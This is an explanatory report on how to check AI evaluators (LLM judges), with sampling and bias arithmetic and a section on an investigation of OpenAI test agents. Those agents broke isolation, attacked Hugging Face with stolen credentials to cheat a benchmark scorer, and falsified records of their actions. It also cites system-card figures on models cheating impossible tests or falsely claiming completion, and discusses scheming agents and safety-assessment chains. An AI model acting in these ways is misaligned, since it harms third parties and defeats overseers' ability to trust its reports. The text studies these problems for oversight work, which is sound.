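An invented case shows why. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge misgrades 100 of the answers. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, half of its 200 flags are wrong, because all 100 of its errors are false alarms. Each human label is then as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. If half of the judge's errors are misses and half are false alarms, that figure is only about 1.25.

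The theorem assumes that the estimate is unbiased and that people label items chosen uniformly at random. It covers pass-or-fail verdicts, and Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit on prediction-powered inference for judges that give probabilities. The main way around this limit is to find a task that is easier to judge than to do, which may include code with thorough tests. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles, and each label could be worth up to four. There is little reason to expect that much advantage on a task that is hard to supervise.

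In practice, judges usually reduced the number of human labels needed by less than the limit allows. On MMLU, they cut it by less than half unless one of the leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to newer ones too. A newer judge can exceed the limit only if it is better at judging than the newer model it evaluates is at answering.

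A judge with a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the judge rejects a random 5% of its answers. The judge agrees with the truth on 90.5% of answers and gets the pass rate exactly right, but its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are wrong, so the developer needs as many human labels as they would without the judge.

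Agreement with human labels is also a poor guide to whether a judge ranks models correctly. A judge that is right on 85% of every model's answers could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without more information, its ranking of two models is certain to be correct only if they are more than 30 points apart. Because the bias can differ for each model, a developer comparing ten models needs a human-labeled sample for each, which takes 4,000 labels at 400 per model.

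### Deciding how many items people should label, and which

A developer can calculate the number of human labels before starting. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the problem as two-stage sampling, in which the judge rates all N items and people rate a random n of them. If people working without the judge would have to rate n* items, then with it they need

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

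R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and what the judge's ratings predict, which the developer estimates in a pilot study. For a target of n* = 200, the formula gives:

| R² | Judge rates 400 items | Judge rates 2,000 items | Judge rates any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |

The number of human labels never falls below n*(1 − R²), so after a point, buying more AI verdicts is a waste of money. At R² = 0.5, the minimum is half of n*, the same as Dorner and colleagues' limit. A developer who plans on R² = 0.7 is therefore assuming that the judge is better at its task than the model is.

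A small pilot can easily overestimate R². If it gives 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, the 65 human labels in the table are worth only about 106, and the study will be much less precise than planned. Rounding R² down protects against this and has little downside.

People should label a larger share of the items where the judge is less reliable. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and an LLM ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In Kim's example, half of 1,000 items are of a kind with an R² of 0.8 and half are of a kind with an R² of 0.3. To match 200 human labels, people need to rate at least 94 items, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Sampling both kinds equally would take about 101, and a poor split of 150 and 45 would take 195. The best split's advantage over equal sampling is usually small, reaching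 about 13% when the R² values are as far apart as 0.8 and 0.1.

Uneven sampling helps far more when faults are rare. With the 10,000 logs, a developer could have people read all 575 flagged logs, which contain 80 faults, and a random 500 of the others. The random sample will contain about one fault on average, and there is a 35% chance that it will contain none. If it contains none, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.6% of the unflagged logs are faulty, which puts the overall rate between 0.8% and 1.4%. Reading 1,075 logs chosen at random from all 10,000 would give a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way and would find only about 11 of the faulty logs. Having people read every flagged log also removes the need to estimate the false-alarm rate separately.

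The developer must record each item's probability of reaching a reviewer and weight its label by the inverse of that probability. For example, each fault found in the sample of 500 unflagged logs represents about 19 faults among all 9,425. If reviewers choose the logs that look interesting, these probabilities are unknown and the formulas no longer apply.

### Separating one bias from another

An overall correction doesn't show which cases the judge gets wrong. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offer a statistical model for finding out. It explains each score as a sum of effects:

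score = baseline + grader + evaluated model + (grader × evaluated model) + item + length

The grader effect measures leniency, and the product term measures whether a grader favours a particular model. An average can hide such favouritism, as in this invented example:

| | Human's average score | AI grader's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by model A | 6 | 7 |
| Answers by model B | 6 | 5 |
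| All answers | 6 | 6 |

The product term shows that the AI grader rates model A a point too high and model B a point too low, which a comparison of the overall averages would miss. If model A also writes longer answers, the length effect can help show whether the grader favours the model or just the length, provided both models produced some long and some short answers.

The full method places each answer on a continuous hidden scale and estimates where one score ends and the next begins. It doesn't add up the scores directly, because the step from 3 to 4 may not mean as much as the step from 9 to 10. It gives a range of plausible values for every effect, so a developer can see whether an apparent bias might be due to chance. If the whole range lies close to zero, the developer can treat the bias as negligible.

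Dubois and colleagues also include a term for how a grader treats particular items. This helps separate random disagreement from a recurring pattern, which a single agreement figure can't do. Their examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how biased real graders are. The method also finds only effects the developer thought to include. If a grader overrates confident answers and nobody has recorded how confident each answer sounds, the bias will appear as noise or as favouritism towards a confident model.

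### When people share the judge's errors

Each of these methods treats the human label as correct. In the earlier example, the judge passes 80% of answers and people pass 72%. If another 10% of the answers contain a flaw that both miss, the true pass rate is 62%. The human label and the judge's verdict agree on those answers, so the difference between them is zero, and the developer still reports 72% however many answers people label.

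Shared errors also make the judge look more useful than it is. In this example, R² is 0.48 when the developer calculates it from the human labels, but would be 0.29 with correct labels. Kim's formula would then give a smaller number of human labels to collect because people and the judge make the same mistakes.

Deference to the judge has a similar effect. Suppose the people who label the 400 answers can see the judge's verdicts, and as a result give up half of their disagreements with it. The average difference then shrinks from 8 points to 4, and the estimate rises from 72% to 76%. The standard error falls from 1.7 points to 1.3, so the worse estimate looks more precise.

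Some of the labels may not come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the measured agreement is therefore with another model, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including crowdworkers. A developer can therefore use a few labels from a better source to correct ordinary reviewers, just as the reviewers correct the judge. In the example, people and the judge both pass 70% of the answers. If specialists with the raw data re-examined 50 of those, they would find about 7 with the hidden flaw, which would lower the estimate from 72% to about 62%. This correction would have a margin of error of about seven points, but it would remove a ten-point error that thousands more ordinary labels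 would leave in place. Without a better source, the developer knows only how often the judge agrees with people.

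## A real case: investigators who had to rely on AI analysts

In August 2026, three investigators had to rely on AI analysts whose work they mostly had no time to check. A month earlier, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark had found a way to message each other, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

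Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the results and describes errors the investigators' AI analysts made. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the text, but did not pay them.

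### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

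GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, therefore did most of the reading. Running it used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. For each of twelve topics, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, Sol searched the transcripts in pieces. It listed the most relevant entries in each, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked through some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. If the first search missed something, the later stages would probably miss it too.

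The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, or more than 50 pages a day for each investigator. Their reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Checking a claim against the original messages was slow because a message made little sense without the text around it. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis on some topics. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the analysts.

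### Errors the analysts made

Some simple errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting events produced many claims that did not hold up, but it also found some real conflicts between agents.

In one search, a model looked for transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. It found 96, about 7% of the total, but the investigators came across several cases it had missed, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. The investigators think the model missed most of these cases because the falsification was too complex for it to follow.

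Cases found by other means can help correct such a count, because they show what share the search misses. Suppose the investigators had 20 such cases and the search had caught 12 of them. Its detection rate would be about 60%, and its 96 cases would suggest a true total of about 160. Wijk and colleagues do not give a detection rate, so their 7% is best read as a minimum.

A rate can also depend heavily on how the classifier interprets its instructions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some kinds of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

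The investigators discovered some of the most important facts last. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that they learned of the falsified records, and of the agent that had coordinated much of the cheating, only on their third visit. The agent's name, which began with "PHASEONE", had appeared in the messages all along, but they had thought it referred to a phase of a project.

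Part of the delay was due to missing data, since the investigators had only about 285 transcripts until the third visit. But an earlier search for deception had also missed the falsified records. The investigators came across them in follow-up work and only then added a search for them. The underlying problem, as Sloan describes it in *Digital pantograph*, is that a model reading documents to answer a question returns an answer without the new questions that a person would also come away with.

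### Taking the agent's side

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with a description that made the change look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call its account substantially misleading.

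The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it replied that the first might have overstated the concern. Its reason was that the agent had approval from "the board" and may have believed it had the code owner's approval too. But the board was the message board, and the approval came from the other agents. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

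Here a second opinion made things worse. The first account was already too mild and the second was milder still, so anyone who settled between the two would have moved further from the truth. If the second analyst had repeated the first one's account, they would have agreed and both been wrong, and nothing would have prompted a closer look.

A likely cause is that a transcript contains the agent's reasons for each step, and a summary that follows those reasons tends to repeat the agent's excuses. A tester could check this by giving one analyst the full transcript and another only the agent's actions, then comparing their accounts.

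Because of this tendency, Wijk and colleagues worry that their examples may present the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably and make their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

Assuming the worst about every agent would not be a reliable correction. In another transcript, an agent considered a method because it would be "less suspicious". An analyst concluded that the agent was worried about an automatic filter, not a person. That may be right, but a reader can only judge it from the surrounding text.

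### The checks and their limits

The investigators used several checks, each of which could reveal only certain kinds of error:

| Check | Could reveal | Could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing random messages to their authors | Missing transcripts | Misreadings of the transcripts |
| Estimating known times from neighbouring ones | Poor estimates between known times | An error that shifts all the known times equally |
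| Comparing times with OpenAI's exact records | An error that shifts all the times | Rare large errors |
| Looking for categories that the classifier confuses, and merging them | Unreliable distinctions | Messages that belong in neither category |
| Reading passages that the analysts selected | False or exaggerated claims | Events that the analysts left out |

**Tracing messages** showed how incomplete the early data was. OpenAI had chosen most of the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators needed to know what that search had missed. On their second visit, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them.

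OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace only 25% of them. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which the investigators already had. Using the larger set, an analyst tried to trace another 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages and a likely author for six more, and could not explain the remaining one.

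Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one failure in 100, the share of messages from missing agents could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimate that the transcripts they had covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

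This check relied on an AI analyst too. In the first round, a more detailed search by OpenAI identified who wrote six of the 15 messages about the attack, twice as many as the analyst had identified. Misses like these are a cautious error because they make the data look less complete than it is, but crediting a message to the wrong agent can have the opposite effect.

The investigators had to **reconstruct times** because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they checked the date on their computer. An analyst wrote a program to collect these times, and the investigators used them to estimate when the actions in between happened.

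They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so these tests mostly covered the easy parts of the transcripts.

The test would also have given good results if the program had read every time as an hour too early, because the hidden time and its neighbours would all have been wrong by the same amount. A comparison with exact times from OpenAI could expose such an error. The program was right to within seconds for ten actions with known times, and to within a few minutes for ten with estimated times. Ten good estimates are encouraging, but about a quarter of all estimates could still be badly wrong.

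Another result appeared to be wrong because it showed an agent falsifying its record before the message board existed. The investigators think the estimated time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the agent had not falsified anything.

**Merging categories** dealt with a weakness in the classifier that sorted messages by purpose. An analyst had drawn up 56 detailed categories, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned the messages to them. When the investigators grouped the 56 categories into broader ones, they noticed that Terra was very unreliable at distinguishing messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tampering with the scorer, so they combined the two.

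To see why this helps, suppose 600 messages are about transcripts and 400 are about the scorer, and the classifier puts 30% of each group in the other category. It will report 540 and 460, but the total of 1,000 is still correct. However, nobody can tell from the total which kind of tampering was more common. The investigators ran this classification at the last minute and had no chance to inspect what context Terra received with each message.

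**Reading by hand** worked best when a search returned only a few results. A search for agents that had considered alerting people to the misconduct returned ten, of which only three to six were real. The false alarms took little work to remove, but reading the results could not show how many real cases the search had missed. The investigators also read some randomly chosen passages, which can reveal common omissions but will probably miss rare ones.

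### Two conclusions about AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful reports, with confidence that better matched the evidence. Changing the analysts' instructions improved the results somewhat, but the investigators remain less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

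They also concluded that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. The two conclusions are compatible because human researchers had time to read only a tiny part of the material carefully. Doing that would probably have produced fewer false claims but missed much of what happened.

Greenblatt thinks the problem is getting worse, because AI agents' ability to carry out large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand such projects with AI help. This is one investigator's judgement after a single case, though it fits the fact that the analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied and still struggled to explain what those agents had done.

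The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deceived them. The same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack and had worked with other agents on things it knew were unwanted. Wijk and colleagues suggest that reading about this cooperation could have made the analysts more likely to think of colluding too. They noticed no specific lies, and Greenblatt says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage, but they are not confident they would have detected it. The report could have been the same whether an analyst left out an event on purpose or overlooked it.

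## Deciding how far to rely on a checked evaluator

After testing, a developer can use the evaluator alone, with human review, or not at all for this purpose. The choice depends on how many errors will get through, how much harm each would do, and whether later events will reveal them in time to correct them. An evaluator that decides which of 50 draft programs an engineer reads first can often be wrong without doing much harm, but the same evaluator may be unfit to approve a program that controls an insulin pump.

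### When human review is worth its cost

Suppose an evaluator has accepted 1,000 changes to a company's software, five of them faulty, and each human review costs $20. Reviewing all the changes costs $20,000. If reviewers catch 60% of the faulty changes, they stop three, so the review pays for itself only if an undetected fault costs more than about $6,700. If they catch 20%, they stop one, and a fault has to cost more than $20,000. In general, review is worthwhile if

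cost of an undetected error > cost of one review / (share of accepted items that are faulty × human catch rate)

This leaves out the cost of sound changes that reviewers wrongly reject, which raises the threshold.

If a fault costs $500, the company should use the evaluator alone. If a fault costs $15,000 and reviewers catch only 20%, the review costs more than it saves, but without it the five faults cost $75,000. If the 1,000 changes are worth less than $75,000, the company shouldn't accept changes based on the evaluator alone. It needs better reviewers, a test that runs the code, or a different way of deciding.

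Averages like these are useful for losses that a company can absorb many times, but they are a poor guide when a single error could do irreversible harm, because there may be no later verdicts to spread the loss over.

How long a fault stays hidden also matters. If the evaluator misses five faults each week and each is found after four weeks, about 20 are undetected at any time. If none is found, there are 260 after a year. When faults surface, the developer also learns how often the evaluator fails, so a mistaken decision to rely on it doesn't last long. A year without complaints is no evidence that the evaluator works if the faults it misses wouldn't surface in that time.

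| | Errors surface soon and are cheap to fix | Errors stay hidden or do lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most of the evaluator's errors | Use it alone, and have people review a sample | Use it with human review of every accepted item |
| Reviewers catch few of them | Use it alone, and record the errors that surface | Don't use it for this purpose |

A developer who can't rely on an evaluator can sometimes change the decision instead. For example, releasing a program to 1% of its users first can reveal faults while they affect few people.

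### What can end a chain of checkers

If a second AI model checks the evaluator, something then has to check the second model, and so on. Adding checkers helps if each one catches some errors that the others miss. Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors, independently of one another, together miss one in a thousand. But if every available model misses the same 2% of errors, adding more of them can't bring the miss rate below 2%.

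To end the chain of models checking models, a developer needs a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. For a mathematical proof, Lean's kernel can provide this check, provided a person confirms that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. For a forecast, the observed outcome can serve as the check if it is known before the decision has to be made. In other cases, the dispute depends on a question that a person can answer, such as which version of a library a system runs.

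Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate as an oversight method, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align AI far more capable than people. In an August 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said Resolution plans to automate much of its theoretical research because computers can check proofs. Such a proof might show that an oversight method works in a mathematical model of a future AI, but somebody would still have to judge whether the real AI will resemble the model, because the proof can't establish that.

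Sometimes nothing can end the chain. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a future agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The experiment uses a different model, built to study the problem. No program can calculate the answer, experts may disagree, and the outcome may not be known until the agent is in use. A developer who acts on an evaluator's verdict in such a case is simply trusting the evaluator, and should say so.

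### Why safety research is the hardest case

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Today's agents and human researchers study the next agent and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

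Each assessment therefore also depends on the assessments of earlier agents. If each assessment had an independent 3% chance of wrongly clearing an agent, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 26%. Assessors also have to judge whether people will be able to check the new agent's research well enough to assess the next agent.

Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors even if none of the agents is scheming, because the assessment depends on judgements that people make badly. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. They then have to decide what the results imply about the powerful AI and combine many uncertain results into one probability. An agent that learns from people's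 judgements on these questions will also learn their mistakes.

Human researchers make errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to spot:

1. Training favours work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss.
2. Agents may make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
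3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so the same error can appear in many studies.
4. Agents can produce far more research, which makes the connections between studies harder to see.
5. A way of aligning superintelligent AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

The evidence for these problems is uneven. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made people accept more wrong answers, and several studies have measured shared errors between models. The volume of material was a problem in the Hugging Face investigation. The prediction about arguments that nobody can follow concerns future systems, and we can't learn much about it from current models.

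Unfamiliar mistakes could be harder or easier to notice. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A reviewer who reads the file names would probably spot that. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors current models make are relatively easy to catch.

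One error can also affect many later studies. If some agents design a measure of success and others try to score better on it, a flaw in the measure affects every study that uses it.

In most fields, further work or practical use exposes mistakes. A team trying to make a model better at programming trains it, tests it and soon sees whether the change helped. The equivalent test of a safety assessment is what the AI does after deployment, so if the assessment was too optimistic, the developer finds out only when the harm may already be serious. Because such errors are also hard for reviewers to catch, an evaluator's verdict shouldn't be decisive here.

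### Ten studies with one shared assumption

An overall assessment can be badly wrong even if the uncertainty estimate in every underlying study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would.

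To put invented numbers on this, suppose each study has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that they are all wrong if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then

0.1 + 0.9 × q¹⁰

where q is the chance that a study is wrong for reasons of its own when the assumption is true. To keep each study's total chance of being wrong at 20%, q has to be about 11%, which makes the second term negligible. The result is one in ten, about a million times higher than before, although no individual study has become less reliable.

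| Evidence | Chance that every study is wrong |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 1 in 10 |
| A hundred studies that share the assumption | 1 in 10 |
| Ten studies that share it, and one that doesn't need it | 1 in 50 |

One study of a different kind is therefore worth more than 90 further studies of the same kind. Testing the shared assumption directly would also help. If testing lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 2%, the chance that all ten studies are wrong would also fall to about one in 50.

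Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique, but comparing studies two at a time can miss others. Suppose three studies are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong ones is always either one or three. Any two of them look independent, yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence how training changes it, every study that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

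Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from the safety engineering of other technologies. These diagrams link each conclusion to the evidence and assumptions it depends on, with a probability for each link. They make the arithmetic above explicit, but only for assumptions that someone has thought to include. Asking an agent to pick out a few key studies would leave fewer connections to work out, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

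An audit of an ordinary evaluator can have the same weakness. If one AI model wrote the errors for a planted-error test, produced a set of critiques and served as the second evaluator in a comparison, its blind spots could spoil all three checks, even though they look like separate evidence.

### Replies to the argument

Some researchers expect that models trained on a widening range of checkable tasks will also become good at tasks that people can't check. Irving recalls that when they both worked at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, similarly expected good behaviour to carry over when a model trained to behave well was scaled up. Models already write well, even though no program can grade writing the way it can grade arithmetic. Bowkis and colleagues reply that models learned to write from reliable feedback, because people can usually recognise good writing. People can't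 give equally reliable feedback on what a set of experiments implies about a future AI.

A more targeted approach is to train an agent on a closely related task with known answers. For example, it might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it also becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. And nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over unless they have some way to judge work on the harder task.

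Irving distrusts this kind of generalisation because of his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind model he worked on in about 2022. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much.

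Part of the disagreement can be tested by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and measuring how well the agents continue the work. This would test an agent's judgement against known results. However, people would already have solved all of these problems, so good performance on them would be weaker evidence about problems that nobody has managed to solve.

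#### Better oversight methods

Splitting a hard judgement into subtasks might let people supervise it, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that this is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. They object that experts will still disagree about some of the parts, and that existing methods cannot satisfactorily recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other. In the example of the ten studies, a reviewer could correctly assign 20% to each study and still arrive at one in ten million by multiplying the figures as if they were independent.

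Early tests on research code have been discouraging. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which a judge must tell genuine research code from versions with a deliberately hidden flaw. A debate between AI models gave little or no improvement over a single AI judge. Sending many agents to investigate different possible flaws scored about 0.09 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but this gain could be due to chance. The work is unfinished, and honest mistakes may be easier or harder to find than sabotage.

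Irving wouldn't treat a poor result for debate today as final. He says current models can keep up an adversarial argument for only a few turns before their accuracy drops, while people can argue for hours. Stronger models should manage longer debates, but this also means success with today's models would be weak evidence that debate will work for much stronger ones.

#### Condensing the evidence

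Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its content. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. The new studies would score higher the more accurate those predictions were. Reviewers would have much less to read and fewer connections between studies to work out.

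This score measures how faithfully the new studies represent the old ones, so the new studies would also score well for preserving a shared error. If all ten papers in the example reached the same wrong conclusion, a perfect condensation would reach it too. The benefit has to come from readers of the condensed studies, who may question an assumption more readily when it is stated once in a short paper than when it is scattered across hundreds of long ones.

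#### Science's record of correcting itself

Science has made great progress despite bad individual judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science corrects such errors best where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Belief in the aether also did little damage over those decades, whereas a developer may act on a mistaken safety assessment within weeks.

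This answer is strongest if each new agent is far more capable than the last. If the steps are small, a mistaken assessment may lead to a minor incident that exposes the error before anything worse happens. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, showed that OpenAI's isolation of its agents had failed. Irving doubts that small incidents will always give enough warning, because a model that misbehaves in minor ways while weak could do something much worse once it is able to. Small steps and early incidents give some reason to expect correction, but not enough to rely on it when a decision can't be reversed.

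### The debate between Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject, using the height of a raised hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky proposed that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

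In the 80,000 Hours interview, however, Irving said that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would work even in a simplified mathematical setting. He also said there is still no good solution to the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found. He thinks AI development should already have slowed down.

Irving and Yudkowsky disagree about whether research could change this soon enough. Resolution is pursuing several lines of work, including learning theory, complexity theory and scalable oversight, and Irving expects to need only a few successes. A success could be a method that works in a simplified setting, or the discovery of an obstacle that developers have to deal with. If Yudkowsky is right that institutions like today's can't solve the problem, successes of this size won't be enough.

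In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. On this view, developers have good reason to improve their evaluators now, but not to assume that the same methods will still work on much more capable models.

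### Developers' own models as evaluators

According to Irving, as models get stronger, the leading developers all plan to have models help supervise them, alongside training for good character and close monitoring. He believes, but isn't certain, that developers already train models on hard-to-grade tasks by having a model judge the results. This works until the model in training learns to exploit the judge. He compares the problem to training a Go program against a single opponent of fixed strength, where the program learns moves that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one.

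Bowkis and colleagues cite results from two 2026 system cards, the documents developers publish to describe a new model and how it did in tests. These results are a reason for caution. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

These figures come from models doing tasks rather than judging them, and the tasks were extreme cases. But an evaluator faces a similar situation when it can't tell whether a piece of work is sound and should say so. A developer can test whether it does by including some items that nobody could judge from the material supplied and counting how often the evaluator passes or fails them anyway.

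The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also reports a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. Bowkis and colleagues mention such surveys as an implicit way of reaching an overall safety assessment. Staff can draw on long experience with a model, and their answers needn't depend on an AI evaluator. But they can report only the problems they noticed, so a survey is least informative about errors that people tend to miss.

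A developer could use another company's model as the evaluator. This would prevent a model from grading its own work, but the two models would still share many errors. Readers of a system card therefore need to know which model gave each verdict and how the developer checked those verdicts.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give its readers enough information to disagree with the decision. It should state:

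- the decision the evaluator will inform, and the exact model, prompt and rubric that the auditors tested;
- its detection rate and false-alarm rate, with margins of error, the kinds of error tested and the source of the correct verdicts;
- how common faults are likely to be in real use, and what share of accepted items would then be faulty;
- the reviewers' measured catch rate, and whether they saw the evaluator's verdict before judging;
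- every AI model that helped with the audit, what it did, and how often it misses the same errors as the evaluator;
- the formal check, observed outcome or human judgement on which each main conclusion finally rests, or a plain statement that there is none;
- the assumptions that several results share, and how likely each is to be false;
- what an undetected error would cost, and how and when anyone would notice it;
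- the changes that would require a new test, such as a new version of the evaluator, a different kind of work, or the use of its verdicts in training.
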